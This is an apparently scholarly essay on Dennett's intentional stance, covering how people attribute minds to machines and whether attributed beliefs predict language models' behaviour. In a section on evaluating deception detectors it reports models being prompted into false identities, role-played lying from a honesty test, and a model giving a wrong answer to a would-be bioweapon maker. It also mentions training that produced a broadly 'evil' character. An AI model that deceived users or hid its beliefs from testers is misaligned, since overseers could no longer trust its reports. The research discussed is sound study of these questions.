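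Braitenberg thought that inventing such a machine is much easier than working out its design by watching it, and that people who try to work it out will usually guess something too complicated. He did not test this on an audience, but his vehicles make the mistake easy to see. Calling a vehicle "aggressive" helps someone predict what it will do if she moves the lamp. But the word also suggests that the vehicle might wait for a better moment to attack, or give up after a few painful collisions, and a vehicle with two sensors and two wires will do neither.

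### Triangles, circles and a runaway alarm clock

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc. The shapes moved around a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door. Heider and Simmel asked one group of 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. Two wrote about birds, and the rest mostly wrote about people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) summarises the typical story as one of pursuit, conflict, fear and escape.

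The students presumably didn't believe that a triangle could be afraid. "The big triangle chases the small one" is a much shorter description of the film than a list of the shapes' positions, so by Dennett's standard the students had found a real pattern. But the pattern existed because Heider and Simmel had moved the shapes that way, not because the triangle had goals.

"Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age", a 1995 paper by György Gergely and colleagues, describes an experiment that used infants' looking times. Infants look for less time at a scene as they get used to it, and longer at something they don't expect. The infants repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the barrier. In one test scene the small circle still jumped, and in another it took the new, direct route.

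The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times. A second group, which had watched the same jump when the barrier was not in the way and the jump was never needed, showed no such preference. So the first group seems to have expected the circle to reach its goal by a sensible route, which is very close to Dennett's rationality assumption. This doesn't show that they attributed beliefs to the circle. Gergely and his colleague Gergely Csibra later argued that infants can form such expectations from the goal, the action and the obstacles, without thinking about mental states.

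Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that three factors affect how readily adults see human qualities in other things. The first is what knowledge comes to mind. We know more about being human than about being anything else, and a face or a voice brings that knowledge to mind. The second is the need to understand and predict what is around us, and the third is the need for company. The theory predicts that a lonely person will see more of a mind in a pet or a gadget than someone with plenty of friends.

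Waytz and colleagues tested the second factor in six studies, published in 2010. In some, participants read descriptions of gadgets as either predictable or unpredictable. One was Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. In one version, the owner could program what Clocky did when someone pressed the snooze button, and in the other she could not tell whether it would run away or jump on her. Participants attributed more of a mind to the unpredictable gadgets. Participants also attributed more human qualities to a thing when they had an incentive to predict it correctly.

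Turing would have expected the result for Clocky. The last of the six studies found that thinking of a thing in human terms made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. The thing itself may be no easier to predict. An owner who decides that Clocky hates her may feel that she understands it and still not know which way it will go.

People may also see minds where there are none for evolutionary reasons. Freire and colleagues describe the psychologist Justin Barrett's view that people have an overactive tendency to detect agents. Missing a predator is far more dangerous than mistaking a windblown bush for one. This might explain why we are quick to suspect that something is alive, but it doesn't explain as well why people confide in chatbots.

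### What a robot was doing with its hands

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues turned Dennett's stances into a psychological questionnaire. They showed 106 Italian speakers 34 scenarios, each made up of three photographs of a humanoid robot called iCub. Participants rated each scenario on a slider between two explanations, one referring to something mechanical, such as calibration, and the other to something mental, such as curiosity. A score of 0 meant that the participant fully accepted the mechanical explanation, and 100 meant that they fully accepted the mental one.

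The average was 40.73, slightly on the mechanical side, but averages for individual scenarios ranged from about 10 to 78. Participants tended to move the slider well towards one end. Of the 89 who had no experience with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 averaged above it.

Marchesi and colleagues emphasise that the overall average was significantly above 0. That threshold is easy to exceed, because the slider started at 50 and a participant who never moved it would have scored 50. The differences between scenarios are better evidence that something about the robot's behaviour affected people's answers.

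The presence of people in a scenario may have been one such influence. Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between scenarios with and without people, based on an analysis of which items varied together. But their scores for individual items suggest a difference. The eleven scenarios with one human average about 54, and the 21 with the robot alone average about 35. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because the two scenarios with two humans average only 29 and the scenarios also differ in other ways.

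Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) developed a second version of the Intentional Stance Test in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*. Veit and Browning, in *Social Robots and the Intentional Stance*, cite that paper as evidence that people take the intentional stance more readily when they see a robot interacting with humans than when they see it alone.

Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer raised the puzzle of why people say a social robot is only a machine but talk to it as if it were a real agent. They proposed that people treat the robot as a depiction of an agent, much as an audience treats an actor playing a prince. In response, Veit and Browning suggest that people also switch between the design stance and the intentional stance. The owner of a robot dog may call it over because she expects it to want attention, then turn it upside down to look for the battery compartment, without changing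 her mind about what it is.

This explains how one person can do both without contradicting herself. It also explains why people differ, since their goals and experience with robots vary. But unless we know in advance what makes someone switch, the account will fit almost anything the owner does. Veit and Browning acknowledge that it needs more experiments, and they regard it as an addition to Clark and Fischer's account.

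### ELIZA

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described a program called ELIZA that could hold a typed conversation. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each sentence for keywords, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and inserted part of the user's sentence into a ready-made reply. If a woman typed that her mother took care of her, ELIZA could print a question about who else in her family did. If it found no keyword, it could print a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can reasonably reply this way while seeming to know nothing about the world.

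Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, started a conversation with it and soon asked him to leave the room. He was alarmed that such a simple program could affect people so strongly. The story is weaker evidence than often assumed that she believed ELIZA understood her, because people also keep diaries private without believing that a diary understands them.

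Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for reading more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify. Anyone who relied on the intentional stance with ELIZA would soon make bad predictions, for example by expecting advice that depended on knowing what a mother is. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever claim that the impression of talking to someone quickly disappears with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a large language model. Freire and colleagues reply that language models can also become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more consistent performance might simply make the ELIZA effect stronger. That is possible, but a program that keeps behaving as the intentional stance predicts has at least passed a test that ELIZA fails.

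### What people attribute to chatbots

Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 American adults for a paper published in 2024. Two-thirds of them attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, according to the University of Waterloo, and those who used it more often were more likely to. Colombatto told the university that for most of the general public "AI consciousness is already a reality".

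Participants rated ChatGPT from 1, meaning that it clearly has no conscious experiences, to 100, meaning that it clearly does. The two-thirds included everyone who chose 2 or more.

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) repeated the question with 410 Americans in the summer of 2024. This time 57% chose a number above 1, but the median rating was only 6. Most of these people would not rule consciousness out completely, but they were far from believing in it.

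The share who gave the lowest possible rating rose from 33% to 43% in the thirteen months between the two surveys. The surveys don't show the growing public readiness to see current technology as conscious that *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes. They don't show a decline either, because the second survey included an additional task and had different participants. *AI and Consciousness* also mentions a 2023 study by Scott and colleagues, in which most participants were willing to attribute some consciousness to a robot vacuum cleaner. Answers like these probably reflect caution as well as conviction.

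Participants in the 2025 paper also gave average ratings of 59 out of 100 for ten capacities related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and 12 for ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. So people can think of a chatbot as knowing and deciding things without thinking that it feels anything. The intentional stance doesn't require them to attribute feelings to it, since a chess player can predict a program's moves from its goals without considering whether it has feelings.

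This difference also affected what people did. Participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answer after seeing advice supposedly from ChatGPT. The advice really came from earlier participants and was right only 62% of the time. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took the advice more often. Those who rated it as more conscious did not, although they were more likely to say they trusted it in general.

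What people attribute to a system also depends on what others tell them about it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) based three short videos, each under five minutes long, on Dennett's three stances. The videos presented language models as machines, as tools and as companions. The researchers assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge to watch one video or none. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

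| Kind of capacity | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so participants weren't only repeating what they had heard. A second experiment, with 604 people in August 2025, produced the same pattern. In that experiment, people who had watched the machine video were also less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

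The machine video did not reduce the mental capacities people attributed to the models. Turing expected people to stop seeing intelligence once they knew the rules, but these participants had not found out the rules in his sense, because nobody can predict a language model's answers after a five-minute explanation of how it generates text. The result is therefore not evidence against him.

The videos don't match Dennett's stances very closely either. A companion is someone we like and confide in, but the intentional stance is equally useful for predicting an enemy. The results show that presenting a model as a friend changes what people attribute to it, which is slightly different from showing what happens when people predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent.

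### "You eat so healthily!"

In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) had 59 native Mandarin speakers read short exchanges. In one, a woman says that she has eaten fried chicken all day and receives the reply "You eat so healthily!" Some participants believed that the replies came from another person, while others believed that the same replies came from an AI companion.

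Each participant read 40 replies that made sense only as irony. People who thought a human had written the replies recognised about 28 as ironic, on average, and attributed about 6 to a misunderstanding. When the supposed writer was an AI, the averages were about 22 and 16. Rao and colleagues conclude that people take only a "partial" intentional stance towards an AI.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that people are less likely to credit an AI with a joke, and perhaps with the understanding of its listener that a joke requires. Someone who thinks the AI misunderstood the remark about fried chicken may still be treating it as wanting to say something nice and falsely believing that the food was healthy. Attributing a false belief to the AI is part of taking the intentional stance toward it.

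Rao and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the participants' scalps. From about half a second after the key word, ironic replies produced a larger positive wave than literal ones, and this difference was smaller for the AI (0.35 microvolts, against 0.62 for a human). They take this as a sign that people attributed less intention to the AI. But the difference was also smaller among participants who considered AI sincere and trustworthy, and in their case the researchers take it as a sign that the irony was easier to understand. Both explanations may be true, but the recordings alone aren't enough to determine which applies to which group.

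### Predicting without believing

People can respond to a machine socially without believing it has a mind. Rao and colleagues describe an experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues in which people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They rated it higher when that computer asked for the rating than when a computer in another room asked or when they filled in a paper form. They behaved as people do when they avoid criticising someone to his face, though few of them can have thought the computer would be hurt.

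People may also use mental words without meaning them literally. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that surveys usually treat people's reports as their beliefs, although someone can say a chatbot is conscious without believing it. The paper also distinguishes explicitly saying that a chatbot is conscious from implying it, for instance by saying the chatbot cares.

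There is some evidence that people distinguish between describing a system as having mental states and believing that it has them. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial agents that they acknowledge don't have them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative behaviour by chatbots, some participants explained a flattering answer as an attempt to persuade them, even though they recognised that the system was statistical. These explanations affected whether people blamed the model, its designers or themselves.

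Dennett would describe these users somewhat differently from how they describe themselves, since he thinks belief requires only being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. He would still have to agree that using the stance differs from accepting his theory of it. People who have never heard of Dennett, or who think he is wrong, can use the stance to predict the Oxford colleges, the mouse and the chess program.

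Consciousness is a separate matter. *AI models as consciousness attributors* distinguishes whether a system is conscious from what leads people to say that it is. It describes an earlier survey in which a language model's emotional expression and reflection on its own thinking did more to make it seem conscious than its apparent knowledge did. The same cue made some participants more inclined to see consciousness and others less. A company that wants its chatbot to seem conscious can therefore work on how it talks about feelings without making it better at answering questions.

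### Counterfeit people

Dennett had spent decades defending people who attribute beliefs to machines, but he was horrified by machines that people might mistake for human beings. Dennett (2023), in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, accused companies of vandalism for using AI to generate fake people, and argued that they should be liable for it. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, found it notable that Dennett was so scathing about the AI community, which included many of his admirers.

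Dennett thought that even experts find it almost impossible not to take the intentional stance towards something that talks sensibly to them. His main fear was political. *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023) argues that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that whoever controls our attention will control us. Counterfeit people could distract and confuse voters and exploit their fears until the voters accepted their own subjugation.

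Dennett wanted governments to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them on, as they do with counterfeit money. He also hoped to adapt technical measures against forged banknotes, such as hidden patterns that photocopiers can detect.

This fits Dennett's relaxed attitude towards the chess computer. The computer's opponent knows she is playing a machine, and the program really does pursue checkmate. Someone who takes a chatbot for a friend will expect it to want what a friend would want for her. If a company has designed it to keep her talking or to sell her something, that expectation may fail when it matters. She would do better to ask what the product is for and what its makers want, but she has no reason to if she thinks she is talking to a person.

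The experiments give some support to Dennett's remedy, but less to his claim that the intentional stance is almost irresistible. Rao's participants interpreted the same words differently when they believed an AI had written them, and many of Marchesi's participants preferred mechanical explanations for a robot with a face. Knowing what they were dealing with changed which mental states people attributed, though they still attributed some.

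## Whether attributed beliefs predict what language models do

A chatbot is a believer under Dennett's definition if we can reliably predict what it will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it, regardless of how it strikes its users. Researchers can test this by comparing those predictions with those of a simpler explanation, as we compared the lectern's supposed beliefs with the fact that it stays put.

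### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) turned this comparison into a calculation. They call something a device if an observer describes it by how it reacts to its inputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by the goal it pursues. The observer calculates how probable the behaviour she has seen is under each description. If she initially considered the two descriptions equally likely, then by Bayes' rule the ratio of those probabilities gives the odds that she is watching an agent.

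A hypothetical mouse turns left or right ten times in a maze. The food is always on the left, and the mouse goes left nine times. If the mouse were a device that tossed a coin, this series of turns would have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. If it were an agent that went towards food 90% of the time, the probability would be 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. The agent description therefore makes the observed series about 40 times more probable.

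But describing the mouse as a device that turns left 90% of the time, wherever the food is, also gives a probability of 0.039. Moving the food to the right will distinguish the two descriptions, while more trials with food on the left won't. If the mouse now goes right, the agent description gave that choice a probability of 0.9 and the device description gave it 0.1, a ratio of nine to one. If the mouse goes right nine times out of ten, the ratio in favor of the agent description is 9⁸, or about 43 million, to one.

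Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that they steered around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle, when described as a device, responds only to what is in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ sets of rules. When described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some proportion of mistakes. The calculation averages over all the devices and all the agents, so neither description gains an advantage from having its best candidate picked afterwards. The odds below are calculated from the probabilities they report.

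| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | about 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon counts as agency because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple reactions would have got the triangle there. The random moves show that comparing only two hypotheses can mislead, because assuming that every direction was equally likely would have fitted those moves better than either description.

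The result also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In another run, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon and then turned back for the green one. The evidence favors the device by about a trillion to one if agents have to stick to one goal, but it favors the agent by about 700 trillion to one if they can occasionally change goals.

How much an agent description helps also depends on the observer's resources. Orseau and colleagues consider an observer with unlimited computing power who prefers whichever description has the shortest program. For her, the agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most a fixed amount, because a program that works out what any agent would do is itself a device. Her position is much the same as that of Nozick's Martians. For observers with limited computing power, the difference can be enormous. AlphaGo, a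 program that plays the board game Go, has a network that can choose strong moves without looking ahead. A device description of that network is mostly a huge list of numbers, while the agent description can be as short as "it wants to win at Go."

The comparison leaves out the design stance, so the result is less decisive than it looks. A rule such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right" already resembles a simple design. Predicting better than such rules does not mean that the intentional stance would predict better than a good account of how the system works.

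### Sixteen questions about one patient

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually then trained to act as an assistant. A researcher can test one by asking about the same unknown fact in many different ways. If the model has a belief about that fact, its answers should be consistent.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models this way in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), using 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. One profile described a 70-year-old man who reported neither high blood pressure nor diabetes. The second was Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, the models read about a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce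 the higher average result.

Each case came with 16 questions. In three, the model estimated how likely the unknown fact was, as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other 13, it made a decision. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 were four versions each of three framings, in which the model had to act if the probability was above a stated threshold, weigh the stated costs of two kinds of error, or accept or decline a bet.

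The three framings are equivalent. Someone who thinks the patient has a 25% chance of kidney disease should accept a bet that wins 4 points if he has it and loses 1 if he doesn't, because the average gain is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points. She should decline if the prize is 2 points, because she would lose 0.25 points on average. The first bet is worth taking if the probability is above 20%, and the second if it is above 33.3%. So she should also screen the patient if the stated threshold for screening is 20%, but not if it is 33.3%.

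Smolin and Wilder represent the model's supposed degree of belief by a number *z* between 0 and 1, which nobody observes directly. They estimate it from some of the answers and use it to predict the others. For a decision between yes and no, the link is

logit Pr(yes | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0,

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*). The fitted numbers α and β belong to the question, not the patient. If *t* is the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, the formula says that the odds of a yes are the odds of *z* divided by the odds of *t*, raised to the power β.

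For example, suppose the threshold *t* is one third (odds of 1 to 2) and β is 4. At *z* = 1/2, the odds are even, which is twice the odds at the threshold, so the odds of a yes are 2⁴ = 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. At *z* = 1/5, the odds are half those at the threshold, and the probability of a yes is 6%. If β were 1, the two probabilities would be 67% and 33%. The probability of a yes therefore depends more sharply on the attributed belief when β is larger.

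The link has to be simple because one number with enough decimal places could encode all 16 answers if the researchers could decode it however they liked, just as someone with a long enough codebook could find a chess game in random flickering. Here a higher *z* must always make a yes more likely. The model's answers must also be independent of each other once *z* is fixed, so *z* has to account for any correlation between them.

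### Strong models and weak ones

To test the predictions, Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* on new cases from the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, estimating *z* from the decisions to predict the probability answers. One of their measures, the concordance index, is how often the prediction correctly orders a pair of cases in which the model's answers differed. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Predictions for weaker models were much worse, and the models' order by predictability roughly matched their order on a published index of capability.

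These figures measure how well an observer can predict the model, so a model with firm but mistaken views about kidney disease could still score highly.

Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test, similar to moving the mouse's food. They fitted the formula on two of the framings and predicted answers in the third, so the observer might have to predict a model's bets without having seen it bet. They did the same with the three domains, and then changed the framing and the domain together. For the best models, the predictions still ranked the decisions almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, accuracy fell considerably.

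The weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. When the question was about a bet, many needed a higher probability before they would act. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion, which needn't be irrational. They suggest that even these models have degrees of belief of a sort, because their answers vary together, but that the models don't consistently convert them into probabilities. In the strongest models, the difference between framings largely disappeared.

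Someone who wants to know what a strong model believes can simply ask it. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Giving *z* a second dimension, in case the answers reflected two things rather than one, barely changed the predictions.

The strong results support attributing beliefs to the best models, but they don't test the whole intentional stance. The questions included the thresholds, costs and prizes, so the observer knew what the model was supposed to want. The tests also didn't compare the belief-based explanation with a rival explanation of the kind that Orseau and colleagues used. An ordinary medical risk calculator that computed a percentage and compared it with a threshold would pass the kidney test perfectly. Every question also included an instruction to reason before answering, so the model could have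 written down a probability and then made the same comparison.

Dennett could accept that the calculator has a belief in the same minimal sense that a thermostat does. But the calculator would be useless at Werewolf, while the same language model can give coherent answers about kidneys, liars and survey experiments. This range is a good reason to attribute richer beliefs to the model.

Smolin and Wilder tested only unknowns with two possible answers and decisions made in one step. They say that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. They also left out cases where a model failed to give a readable answer to all 16 questions, which removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. This may make the weaker models look slightly better than they are.

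### Telling Gemini that it is Qwen

The kidney questions gave a model no obvious reason to hide its belief or play a role. Attributing beliefs becomes much harder when the prompt, the text a model receives, gives it such a reason.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) faced this problem at Google DeepMind when they considered how to test a detector for strategic deception, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Testing a detector requires examples in which researchers are confident that a model was deceiving someone, and to be confident they have to know what the model believed and wanted.

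They adopt Dennett's view of belief. In one experiment, the prompt told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model. Gemini then said that it was Qwen, though without that prompt it calls itself Gemini. They found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim unless they used convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen or prompts designed to get round its training. The claim was not this persistent when they told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the original prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed, rather than leading it to lie.

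Another prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents underneath the White House. After a possible breach, the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, and assured him the facility was completely secure. The prompt comes from a test called MASK, which would count the reply as dishonest. But a novelist who writes a lying character isn't lying to her readers. When Smith and colleagues told models that had received MASK prompts to stop role-playing and describe themselves, the models almost always did. When asked who would write such prompts, Gemini very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

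The request to stop role-playing helps distinguish a model that is acting from one whose belief has been changed by the prompt. Both explanations predict the same words until the request, but a model that is acting should then stop, while one whose belief has changed should carry on. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because a model might also have learned to obey that particular request.

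Murray Shanahan and colleagues set out an early version of this idea in 2023, which Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe in *Where is the Mind?* On Shanahan's account, a language model can play many different characters. Someone talking to a model that is playing a secret agent would do well to predict what the agent would say, but would be wrong to assume that the model shares the agent's beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin think this account understates how far training leads a model to play one character most of the time, a helpful assistant.

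Role play is less of a problem with animals, partly because we have a fair idea of what they want. Smith and colleagues list feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. If we know what a creature wants and see what it does, we can often infer what it believes. With a language model we may know neither its beliefs nor its goals, so many combinations of the two fit its behaviour. The same difficulty made Quine distrust talk of belief.

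The same behavior can have very different explanations. In one example, a user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question about viruses will help him make a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so to disrupt his plans. Without that admission, the wrong letter would look like an attempt to mislead him. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was probably trying to refuse while also following the instruction to answer with a letter. It is also possible that Gemma wanted to deceive the user but couldn't keep from telling him.

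Conversations offer little evidence of a chatbot's beliefs beyond what it says, because talking is nearly all it does. If a man says he has no money and then pays for dinner, the payment shows that his statement was false, but if a chatbot contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement to believe. *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments* makes a related point about a user who types that he needs to shut a model down and asks whether it minds. Typing those words doesn't shut anything down, so a polite reply isn't good evidence of what the model would do if someone tried to shut it down. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that write software or use other tools, because these have more opportunities to act against what they say.

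They also suggest changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour changes. For example, a dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, and then play in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, simple learning looks like the better explanation. Researchers can try many more variations on a model than on a dog, since they can rewrite its prompt and start again, but each rewrite may also change what the model believes.

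### The network, the conversation or the character

Gemini's network produced a claim to be Gemini in one conversation and a claim to be Qwen in another. These claims look inconsistent only if we attribute them to the same believer. If each conversation has its own believer, neither believer has necessarily contradicted itself.

Beckmann and Butlin set out the main candidates for the believer. The first is the network itself, defined by its structure and the numbers it learned in training. The second is a particular piece of hardware running the network, but one chip can handle several conversations at once, and a company may process successive parts of one conversation in New York, Texas and California. The third is the network as it takes part in a single conversation, wherever the computing happens. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, which continues even if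 the company switches to a different network halfway through the conversation.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, writing as interpretationists in 2025, held that we should look for whatever we can predict well by attributing a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. They conclude that the network fails this test. It may play a murderer for one user while reassuring another about a rash, and no simple set of desires predicts both.

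If we divided a model too finely, we could posit a new believer whenever a prediction failed, and no attribution would ever be wrong. Attributing beliefs to the model would then be as uninformative as attributing them to a lectern and changing them whenever the porters move it. A conversation is a better candidate for the believer than a single reply, because what the model says early on helps us predict what it says later.

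Smolin and Wilder tried to measure how much a model's belief depends on the conversation. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 30 cases in each domain and had each model write five separate passages of reasoning about every case, without requiring it to settle on a probability. They then had the model continue from each passage five separate times to state a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which passage came before them. One passage might focus on a Werewolf player's evasiveness and another on his helpful suggestions, leading the model to different suspicions.

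The model's answers after one passage also predicted its answers after another better than chance, but answers that followed the same passage were generally better predictors, and sometimes much better. So the network gives its conversations similar beliefs to start with, and each conversation can then develop its own. Attributing beliefs to the network is enough to predict whether a model will name Paris as the capital of France, but predicting how it will vote in a particular game of Werewolf requires reading what it has already written.

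Some philosophers attribute the beliefs to the character. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that, by interpretationist standards, the characters in these conversations have many hallmarks of minds with a continuous psychology. On this view, a character could survive if several networks took turns producing its words. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks a lasting conversational partner is an illusion, because little connects one step of the computation to the next except the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network passes on much more information internally than the transcript contains.

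Interpretationists have less reason to care about those internal connections. They can treat the character as the same believer after a company switches networks if predictions about it keep working, but they have a reason not to if the record of earlier promises is lost in the switch.

Characters can also help predict behaviour across conversations. Beckmann and Butlin describe research in which training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code made it behave like a broadly "evil" character in unrelated contexts. An observer who thought only that the model had learned to write insecure code would not have expected this. Beckmann and Butlin therefore count characters among the strongest candidates, alongside the network in a single conversation.

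There may be no single answer to what holds the beliefs. Dennett let an opponent and a repairman describe the same chess computer differently, and an observer could likewise attribute knowledge of France to the network and a suspicion about a player to the conversation. This doesn't harm prediction, but it would make it harder to blame a model for lying, because the accuser would have to say whether the network or the conversation told the lie.

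### Critics of the stance

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that treating a language model as an agent is a category mistake, however well the attributed beliefs predict what it does and however capable it becomes. When a person makes a claim, others can challenge it, ask for reasons and hold her responsible if it is false. People can use a model's output in the same practice, but only they have commitments and answer for them. Fenoglio acknowledges that no behaviour could show otherwise, because agency in this sense depends on a speaker's standing among others.

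Fenoglio's argument is a reasonable account of why we shouldn't let a chatbot take the blame for bad advice, but it is weaker as an objection to the intentional stance. Nobody holds a mouse to its commitments, yet we can predict which way it will run by attributing to it a belief about a cat. The argument does identify a way for the stance to mislead. If a friend tells us about a court case, we assume she has some grounds for thinking it exists. Someone who assumes this about a chatbot may rely on a case it has invented.

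Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the words a model produces have literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intention, and that it can't plausibly have them. An interpretationist will reject the second claim if attributing intentions explains the model's behaviour well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that interpretationism allows even very simple creatures to have such attitudes, and doesn't require them to be conscious or intelligent. The experiment on kidneys and Werewolf doesn't depend on who is right about meaning, because an observer can predict that a model will print "Accept the bet" whether or not the words mean anything when the model prints them.

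A more deflationary objection appears in a passage of the dialogue *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*. On this view, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is not a creature with goals. It just calculates how probable different continuations of a text are, and as far as anyone knows, it contains nothing that could be coherent or incoherent. The claim about probabilities may describe the computation well, but it is hard to use for prediction. To predict whether a model will accept a bet, we would have to know which reply is the most probable continuation. The easiest way to work that out is to ask what a sensible adviser would say given the patient's profile, which means taking the intentional stance towards the adviser. As for the claim about coherence, the strong models' answers did turn out to be coherent.

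The most practical objection is that success on tests may not carry over to untested situations. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, compares a neural network to a machine that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If the machine gets 120 multiplications right, the next entry in the table could still be wrong. We trust a pocket calculator after a few tests because we have a simple theory of how it works, but our only theory of this machine is the table itself. Worden thinks a large network is in the same position because any full theory of it would have to list billions of connections. If so, passing one test would give us no reason to expect the network to pass another.

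That goes too far, because a very simple theory, consisting of a degree of belief and a rule for acting on it, correctly predicted most of the strongest models' decisions in framings and domains that the researchers had not used to fit it. Worden is right that this does not guarantee correct predictions, since even a concordance of 0.9 means putting one pair in ten in the wrong order. The tests also don't show whether the predictions would hold for a model that could gain by misleading its testers.

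## Mechanistic explanation of language models

If a model could gain by misleading us, its answers are poor evidence of what it believes, so it makes sense to examine its internal workings. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's outputs by its internal states and computations. Researchers with full access to a network can read every number it computes, change some of those numbers and run the same prompt again, which no neurologist can do with a patient. When we say that a model knows or plans something, we take out a loan of intelligence, and this research is the obvious place to look for a mechanistic explanation that repays it.

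We could divide the chess program that left the knight alone into a scorer and a chooser because a programmer had written those parts, but nobody wrote parts like these for a language model.

### A design that nobody wrote

Engineers choose a language model's general structure and how to train it. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network then works on each token's list separately. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. During training, a program slightly adjusts the model's connections to make the token that actually came next more probable.

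This explains how a model becomes good at continuing text, but not how it works out that the capital of Texas is Austin. We can take the design stance toward the whole model by assuming that it will act as an assistant, just as the owner of an alarm clock assumes that it will ring at the set time. But we don't know in advance what any particular part of the model does with a question about Texas.

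Dennett allowed functions to be "intended or observed", so researchers can still take the design stance toward a language model's parts if they can find out what those parts do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compare this work with biology because training and evolution are both fairly simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms.

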